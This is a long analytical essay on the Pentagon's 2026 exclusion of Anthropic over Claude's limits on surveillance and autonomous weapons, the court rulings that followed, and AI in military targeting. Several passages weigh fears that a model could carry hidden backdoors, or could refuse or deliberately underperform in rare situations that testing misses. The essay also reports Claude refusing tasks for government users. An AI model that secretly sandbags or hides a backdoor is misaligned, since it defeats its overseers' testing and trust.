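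In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks had used secret documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

The difference matters for security because a model that only reads secret documents can receive them through retrieval. When an analyst asks a question, the software checks which records that analyst may see, then gives the model the relevant ones. If the analyst loses access to a record, the software stops supplying it. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* compares retrieval to a secure room from which people fetch data only when they need it.

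Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, which have no clearance labels. Suppose a model learns from a report about an informant in a foreign ministry. An analyst who has the general clearance for such reports, but no right to see that one, might ask about the ministry and get an answer that reveals the informant. The department could reduce this risk by training a separate model for each group of cleared users, but that would cost more. Removing the report from the archive later would not remove what the model had learned from it, so the department might have to retrain the model.

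In return, the department might get a model that interprets surveillance reports and battlefield assessments better than one trained on public text. Under the plan, companies would train a copy of a model in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and cleared company staff would see them only in rare cases. Officials intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. This order is sensible, because if training on satellite images brings little improvement over retrieval, the department has less reason to risk training on secret reports.

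beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, an extract from the original report, notes that the plan would bring AI companies into closer contact with classified data than before. A supplier that had trained a model on the department's secrets would also be harder to replace, despite the officials' repeated promises to avoid depending on one company.

### The contract clause

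Hegseth's order on contracts removed a limit that suppliers had set. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department's head of acquisition until 8 July to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

The clause changes what a supplier may forbid, but the model may still refuse a request because of its training. The clause also doesn't settle how much human control a weapon needs. Defense One pointed out that the strategy did not mention AI ethics and appeared to hold AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force. But Hegseth did not withdraw the department's existing preference for meaningful human control, so commanders could interpret the rules differently.

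At a White House event in February, Michael told technology executives that the military wanted their models on both classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions on users, according to a Reuters report carried in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. By the end of August, Google and OpenAI had agreed to let the military use their models for "any lawful government purpose", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*, although OpenAI maintains that its agreement still rules out certain uses. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

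## February–December 2026: Anthropic's usage limits and the Pentagon's response

Hegseth's January order turned a demand his department had already made of Anthropic into general policy. In autumn 2025, during talks about how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a later court filing by Anthropic, dates the demand to September.

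Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system finds a target and fires on it without a person deciding to attack.

From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the private talks stayed respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits. Both sides were blunter in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies in a January essay, and news reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

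Both limits had been in Anthropic's defence terms from the start. While they were in force, the department's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. The court found no sign that officials had identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before 2 March 2026. But the department's plans for AI had grown. A limit that never affects a small group of analysts may become an obstacle once officials want frontier models for 3 million people and for battle management.

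### The meeting of 24 February

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The court relied on an account of the meeting from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

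He said that if the company refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the department might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second as too important to lose. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, took the combination as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage. Her inference is strong but not conclusive, because a buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, as an airline might with the only maker of an engine part. But an official who believed that Anthropic might secretly weaken Claude would hardly want to force the company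 to keep supplying it, so the threats make more sense as pressure on Anthropic to sign.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably, and that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to them.

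### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

Trump responded on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department, in another post, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

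Agencies with no part in the dispute complied within days. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were among those that removed or blocked Claude.

The formal findings came afterwards. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that the risk had grown because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed designations under two laws on 3 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

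On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". Michael would probably not have been close to a contract with a company he thought likely to sabotage military software. The email does fit the department's other explanation, that the dispute was about a contract term, because a revised term could have settled it.

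### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Michael and Hegseth had a better argument than their public language suggested. Voters can replace a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can enforce it, but nobody outside Anthropic chose its usage limits. If every supplier could add its own limits, commanders would have to know the usage terms for each model inside their planning tools and weapons, and a company could change those terms in the next contract.

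Joel Thayer wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders uncertain about what they can rely on.

Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but a crew in combat may be unable to make that call. Suppose several aircraft approach a ship at night, too fast for the crew to choose targets themselves, and the crew want an AI system to do it. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare arguably doesn't apply if all the aircraft are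 drones, but it probably does if one of them has a pilot. The ship's officers can't be sure which is the case, and they don't have time to call the company.

A contract term alone would not stop the system from firing, and Anthropic could not have seen the prompt. The department also worried that the model itself might refuse. In the federal appeals court ruling *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. He found that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" that used Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's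 Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The evidence for this worry is thin. The refusals Lin described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version of Claude, so they reveal little about Claude Gov. But testers can't reproduce every situation in a war, and the kind of refusal that only annoys a public health official could get a ship's crew killed in combat.

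The Pentagon also relied on a dispute over a military operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that news articles Anthropic put into the record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the operation, and Michael cited the question as a sign of hostility. Lin noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the February orders that Anthropic had no objection. Katsas nevertheless thought the episode had left the department uncertain whether Claude would work when needed. One question to a vendor is a weak basis for excluding a company, though an officer planning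 the next operation might still want assurance that the company won't question how Claude is used.

### Anthropic's case for its two limits

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons mainly concerned reliability. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to question the department's expertise in running operations. A developer knows things about its model that a customer may not discover in a few weeks of testing. If the developer believes the model will sometimes mistake a civilian for a soldier, it has good reason to refuse to supply the model for autonomous weapons.

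The argument also explains why Anthropic accepted so much other military work. RedState notes that Anthropic's terms allowed weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. An engineer can catch a mistake in a weapon's design before anyone builds the weapon, whereas a mistake by an autonomous weapon may kill someone before a person has seen it.

But a limit based on reliability should change as models improve. If a later Claude identified targets more accurately than trained soldiers, Anthropic would have to lift the limit or find another reason for it. The department could also reply that it can judge better than a software company how often people misidentify targets in combat, and therefore how accurate a machine has to be.

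Anthropic's argument about surveillance was mostly about the law. Amodei wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance of Americans possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If an agency lawfully bought phone-location records for a million people, an analyst spending 10 minutes on each person would need about 83 years of full-time work to establish where everyone lives, works and worships. The agency would have to pick a few hundred people, and would presumably want a reason for each choice. The cost of analysts therefore protected people, so no statute needed to. A language model could remove that protection by going through everyone's records within days, and the purchase would still be lawful.

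Amodei added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is also a reliability problem. For example, an analyst might ask about one foreign suspect and receive a file on every American the suspect had called.

Anthropic's knowledge of its own models gives it no special authority over how much surveillance a democracy should allow, which weakens this argument. Congress is the obvious body to close a gap in the law. Anthropic can answer that it doesn't need such authority to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong, and that Congress had not closed the gap.

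The Pentagon could reject that answer and buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department "may choose its contractors" and that the company had never challenged this. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier. The two courts had to decide whether the government could also declare a company that refused its terms a risk to national security.

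### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers sensitive defence systems. The other, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to its use go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

The first rulings were mixed. On 26 March, Lin, the judge in California, blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The two rulings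 left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude, except in their work for the Pentagon.

The final rulings divided in the same way.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
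| Broadest act covered | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Less intrusive measures | Nothing in the record about which ones officials considered | The department could make a "clean break" |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

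The difference in wording explains why only one designation survived, though both rested on the same facts. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's function when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He had "no reason to doubt" that it did so "with noble intentions", RedState reports, but he held that section 4713 depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, his opinion accepted that Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive was reasonable under the narrower law.

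Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". People read ordinary rules this way. If a library forbids visitors to "tear, deface or otherwise handle" its books, visitors understand that they may still turn the pages.

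The text also gives the majority's reading some support. The list in section 4713 also includes "extract data", which needs no malice, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the acts. Congress also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But the majority's reading is very broad. National Law Review points out that an online service that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a risk, because it might "deny" the government access. A company that can send software updates could count as well.

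Two requirements could still limit such designations. The defence secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In Anthropic's case the majority demanded little on the second point, accepting that examining Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain. It also doubted that the designation had done Anthropic more harm than an ordinary cancellation, noting that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. Henderson warned that a contractor with lawful but disfavoured limits would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

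The two courts disagreed about the facts of the free speech claim. Lin asked first whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and then whether the government would have done the same without them. She pointed to Michael's complaint about the press, the issuing of the orders a day after Amodei's statement, and the decision to announce the punishment before making the formal findings. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the department kept negotiating after the company published its views.

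The majority's evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic's general support for regulation caused the exclusion. It doesn't explain why Michael, in his memo, counted hostile publicity as increasing the danger from a piece of software. The designation probably wouldn't have happened without the contract dispute, but the publicity seems to have affected how severe the government's response was.

### What each court made of the power to change a model

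By August the government had largely abandoned the claim in the 2 March memo that Anthropic could access a running system. It did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company has no control over a model after delivery. Lin wrote that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

The government argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change Claude before delivering it. Lin answered that the department and the cloud companies test each new model before approving it, and that nothing in the record explained why their tests would miss such a change. She also noted that the government feared a secret change "regardless of" its contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the danger, which makes it harder to claim that refusing to sign made the company dangerous.

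Katsas looked at the same stage of the process but focused on what Anthropic did openly rather than on secret changes. He wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that it trained Claude to refuse some requests. He considered manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk. Lin, by contrast, had found that the company could not enforce its limits by technical means.

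Both descriptions can be accurate at different times. After delivering a model, Anthropic has only its contract to rely on, but before delivering the next version it could train that version to refuse whatever the contract forbids. The department therefore has reason to care about a supplier's views. Lin may have put too much trust in testing, because a model that behaves normally on thousands of test questions could still refuse, or give deliberately poor answers, in a rare situation that the testers didn't think of.

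Katsas's argument is too broad because it applies to every frontier developer. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and none can predict exactly what its models will do. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same could be said of the models that replaced Claude. If training a model to refuse is enough to make its developer a supply-chain risk, the secretary can choose which developers to exclude, and courts will have little basis for questioning why he excluded one and not another.

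Lin noted that within weeks of the designation, several agencies were discussing or already using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. An agency that feared sabotage would have had at least as much reason to avoid a more capable model from the same company.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, that Hegseth skipped the notice the law requires, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

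Section 4713 normally requires the department to warn a supplier and let it respond before excluding it, but Hegseth relied on an exception for urgent threats. The majority treated any procedural shortfall as harmless, reasoning that a response from Anthropic would not have changed his decision. That is probably true of Hegseth, but as a general rule this reasoning would give the least protection to suppliers whose customer has already made up its mind. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had also argued in its earlier motion to suspend the designation that the department was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it. The department could reply that removing Claude from its own systems immediately would harm operations.

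Those who asked the court to take the case included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, Law360). A think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek, 2026).

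The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to overrule its panels on questions of presidential power, though three is a small sample. Unless the court overrules the panel in this case, the department can keep excluding Claude.

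### Replacing Claude

Without waiting for the courts, the department had by 1 May, nine weeks after Trump's order, signed agreements with other companies to run AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense counted eight companies, including OpenAI and Google.

Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had other suppliers to choose from, and he was right. Claude's head start on classified networks gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but only until a rival caught up. Once several companies could do similar work, Anthropic's limits determined whose model the military used but had much less effect on what it could do with AI.

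OpenAI accepted "any lawful government purpose", but it says its contract forbids using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. These limits closely resemble the ones that led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.

If the law lets an agency buy and analyse the location records, an "any lawful use" clause would allow it to run a million people's records through OpenAI's model, but a firm ban on mass domestic surveillance would forbid this. OpenAI's contract could avoid the contradiction by defining surveillance so narrowly that the ban covers only what is already illegal. The ban would then add little to the law, and it would shrink if Congress loosened the law. A similar limit on autonomous weapons might also shrink if Hegseth loosened the department's policy.

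The other possibility is that OpenAI's limits do go beyond the law. In that case, the department accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from Anthropic, so it cannot have objected to usage limits in themselves. It might have cared more about who interprets them, or about Anthropic's public criticism. The government blacked out so much of the contract that outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

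In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. He was writing about a rival hours after Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgment needs support from the contract. OpenAI may have one practical advantage, because the engineers it has agreed to provide to military staff might notice a forbidden use that Anthropic could never have seen. But their job is to help the customer use the system, so they might be slow to report it.

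By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Claude to other models, and Vincent reported that it was poised to move the rest by October, so it seems to have missed its 1 September deadline by only a few weeks. That was fast for a change on closed networks, where every new model needs testing and approval. Companies such as Palantir had already built the connections between military data and the models, which probably helped because the department could replace the model and keep much of the software around it.

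The 90% figure shows how much work moved to the new models but doesn't measure how well they do it. A fair comparison would give Claude and its replacements the same classified tasks and count the errors, but the department has published no such results. If the replacements are worse, analysts' work may be suffering because of a dispute over uses that most of them would never have needed. If they are just as good, the department lost little by insisting on its terms, and it no longer depends on one company.

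It is less clear what contractors must do. National Law Review notes that the ban covers the use of Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. That clearly covers an engineer who uses Claude to write code for a missile, but it may or may not cover a payroll department whose accounting software includes Claude. A large contractor might not know which of its programs contain the model. Some companies may find it cheaper to remove Claude everywhere than to work out which uses are banned. That would be closer to Hegseth's original demand that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic altogether, which Lin had ruled unlawful.

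## 2023–2026: War brings AI into command systems

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop its usage limits. The next day the United States and Israel began striking Iran, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the campaign through Palantir's command software, the Maven Smart System. By then journalists had reported that Israel was using AI to suggest targets in Gaza, and Ukraine had put AI on drones. All three countries used AI in the steps leading up to a strike, though at different stages and with different amounts of human checking.

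### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a warehouse. An analyst has to notice it, and intelligence staff have to identify it and check whether a school or hospital is nearby. Someone then finds an aircraft with the right weapon and enough fuel. A lawyer advises the commander, who approves or refuses the strike, and operations staff pass the order to a pilot.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the software's part in this work in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which follows an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes the staff's part.

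| Stage | What staff do | Where AI entered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Collect video, images and intercepted signals | Software puts many feeds on one map |
| Detection | Watch the footage and spot the launcher | Image recognition marks it for an analyst to confirm |
| Target list | Identify it, check no-strike lists, set priorities | Software cross-references records and ranks targets |
| Option | Match the target with available weapons | An algorithm ranks aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike |
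| Approval | Give legal advice and decide | News reports describe automated legal assessments; a person decides |
| Strike | Send the order and assess the damage | The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen |

In a planned campaign, staff do much of this long before anyone fires. They list thousands of possible targets in a database and turn the list into a war plan, which the operations staff later use to write daily orders. Each later stage mostly checks something new. A weapons specialist asks whether a bomb suits the building and a lawyer weighs the expected harm, but both usually rely on the list to identify the building. A mistake in the list can therefore reach the commander after several people have approved the target.

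Much of Maven's speed comes from its access to data. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to its version in 2024. Drew Cukor, who once ran the project, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A better detection algorithm alone would not have removed the manual work that followed each detection. Cameron Stanley of the CDAO said in March 2026 that moving from a detected target to a strike had taken "eight or nine systems", with people copying detections from one to another.

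### Gaza: disputed accounts of target generation

Israel's army has said little about how it uses AI to choose targets, so outsiders rely heavily on journalists' interviews with unnamed soldiers. In November 2023 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call described a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") that recommended buildings to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, had told an Israeli newspaper that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war a new system produced 100 a day. He was comparing a day of war with a much quieter year, so his figures probably exaggerate how much the software contributed.

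In April 2024 the same two outlets reported on Lavender, a system that suggested people, rather than buildings, as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the first two figures are right, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake, although the army did not attack everyone it marked.

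The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. This account overlaps with the one the army disputes more than the denial suggests, because software that compares a person's phone, contacts and movements with those of known militants, and then ranks people by the result, both cross-references intelligence and suggests targets.

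The more important disagreement is over how carefully officers checked each name, and the army's own logs would be the best evidence of this. The officers gave specific details and largely agreed with one another, but they were few and anonymous, and readers can't tell how typical their units were. The army could publish its review times and error rates, but it has an obvious interest in making them look good. The 20-second figure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

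On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian, +972 and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in Unit 8200 said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He said it had found support for parts of the reporting in its own business records, without reading the customer's data.

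Microsoft could do this because the recordings were on its servers. Anthropic cannot do the same to a copy of Claude on a Pentagon network. But Microsoft learned of the problem from journalists, years after the work began, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the August article. Microsoft's decision ended its part in the surveillance, and probably delayed the unit and cost it some money, but there is little reason to think the surveillance stopped.

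### Ukraine opens its battlefield data

Jamming was the main problem for Ukraine's drone pilots. A pilot steers a small attack drone by its video feed, and Russian jamming often cuts that feed in the last few hundred metres. Image-recognition software can keep the drone on course towards a vehicle the pilot has already chosen. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate comes from the field, not a controlled trial. If it is roughly right, a unit that needed about seven drones to destroy a truck now needs one or two.

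Here the pilot picks the truck before the software takes over, and the software only has to follow it for a few seconds. It could still lock on to the wrong vehicle, but it isn't choosing a target from everything on the battlefield.

Such software needs a lot of video to learn from. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Ukrainian system OCHI had collected 2 million hours of drone footage since 2022. In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would let its allies train AI models on battlefield data, including millions of labelled images from combat flights. The early Maven team had struggled to label 150,000 images. Ukraine gets better drone software in exchange for data that no peacetime army could collect.

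The developers train their models on a Ukrainian platform without direct access to the sensitive databases behind it. This restriction is sensible because raw footage can reveal where pilots launch from and how they attack. The Pentagon similarly plans to keep secret training data in accredited centres. A model that only draws boxes around tanks also reveals much less about its training data than a language model trained on intelligence reports might. Russian engineers who capture a drone could still test its software to find out which camouflage it fails to detect.

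### Maven in Venezuela and Iran

Much less is known about the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to Defense One, press reports indicated that Pentagon leaders had used Anthropic's tools to plan the operation. CSIS says Claude reportedly ran through a Palantir system, which the reports did not identify. The reports give no reliable account of whether Claude summarised intelligence, compared routes or drafted orders, so the operation is weak evidence about AI's influence on command decisions.

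The campaign against Iran produced more evidence, mostly about the number of targets struck. American forces struck about 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the total was more than 5,500 by 11 March, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites Central Command figures of more than 13,000 by 9 April.

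The pace fell from 1,000 targets on the first day to a little over 400 a day until 11 March, and then to about 260 a day. Staff had prepared target lists before the war, which probably explains much of the high first-day figure. But the lists must have kept growing, because American forces struck about 7,500 more targets in the four weeks after 11 March, when Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target".

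The claims about speed are harder to check:

- Cooper said AI tools could turn work that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. He did not name the tools or the tasks.
- CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't name an earlier campaign for comparison. The total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range.
- An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a further factor of five.
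- In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

The exercises provide the best of this evidence because they compare two groups doing similar work. But an exercise has no real civilians in the buildings, and none of the four claims includes an error rate.

It is also unclear which part of the work Claude did. The Post reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that the system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. These reports describe Maven as a whole, which contains many models. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on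 for working with the other parts, because Maven could already combine data and assess damage before it had any language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, described a larger role for language models, telling Manson that they can find patterns in thousands of detections, help interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

Responsible Statecraft cites Bloomberg's sources, who called Claude central to Maven, but later events favour Defense One's view. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters in September that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago", and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Michael was in a lawsuit with Anthropic and had reason to make the change sound easy, but Maven evidently kept working with other models. Language models may matter a great deal to Maven even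 if no particular one does. It remains unconfirmed whether any of them first proposed a target that American forces then struck.

### The school in Minab

A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and left the building on its target list.

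The findings reported in March attributed the strike on the school to an out-of-date record and did not establish that an AI system picked the target. Defense One infers that Maven had let planners pick targets faster than they could verify them. That may be what happened, but out-of-date records can also lead to deaths in a slow campaign. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government blamed partly on outdated maps. The school had been separate from the base for about a decade, so analysts had years before the war to correct the record.

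The mistake matters for how an armed force should widen access, because connecting a model to another database lets it use everything in that database, including the errors. A language model might have caught this error if someone had asked it to compare the target list with recent satellite images and report any building that had changed. Wider access could have made the strike more or less likely, depending on whether Central Command used Maven to check old targets as well as to find new ones.

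The Pentagon committed to Maven before a full assessment. On 9 March, in the second week of the war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for fiscal 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management system. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 by May 2026. Responsibility for Maven moved to the CDAO, which the Pentagon renamed the Superintelligence Office in November 2026, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

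### How time pressure turns advice into a decision

Suppose an officer has 60 minutes to review proposed targets. If her staff bring her 20, she has three minutes for each. She can open the video, check when the last satellite image was taken and ask an analyst about anything odd. If software raises the number to 200, she has 18 seconds for each, which is enough to check that the picture matches the label.

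Suppose 5% of the proposals are wrong, and she catches 90% of errors when she has three minutes per proposal but only 30% when she has 18 seconds. With 20 proposals, she faces one error on average and has a 10% chance of missing it. With 200, she faces ten errors on average and misses seven. The number of proposals has risen tenfold and the number of mistaken approvals has risen seventyfold, although the software is as accurate as before. Every strike still needs her approval, but for most of them she is in effect accepting the software's output as the decision.

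With nine more reviewers, each proposal could again get three minutes of review, or she could look only at the 20 most urgent proposals. Either way, the army would lose part of what it hoped to gain from the software, so a commander under pressure to move fast has a reason to avoid both options.

That pressure grows as the software improves. Suppose staff spend 90 minutes finding a target and preparing options, then 30 minutes checking the result. The geospatial agency official's two factors multiply to a 50-fold speedup, which would cut the 90 minutes to about two. The whole process would still take about 32 minutes, less than a fourfold improvement. Checking would then take up about 94% of the time, so anyone who wanted the process to run much faster would have to shorten the checking.

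CSIS is more favourable, writing that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This could be true. An officer who once had to phone three offices to learn what stood beside a target may now see it on her screen, so she could learn more in 18 seconds with Maven than without it. If Cukor's 97% is right, the software also frees a great deal of time for analysis. Commanders can use that time to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. CSIS gives figures for speed and staffing but none for accuracy, so it hasn't shown which choice commanders made.

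The totals from Iran also don't show how much review each target received. One reviewer could have spent 86 seconds on each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, while 20 reviewers dividing the work could have spent almost half an hour on each. Reviewers may also have examined many of the targets months earlier.

### Who defers to the machine

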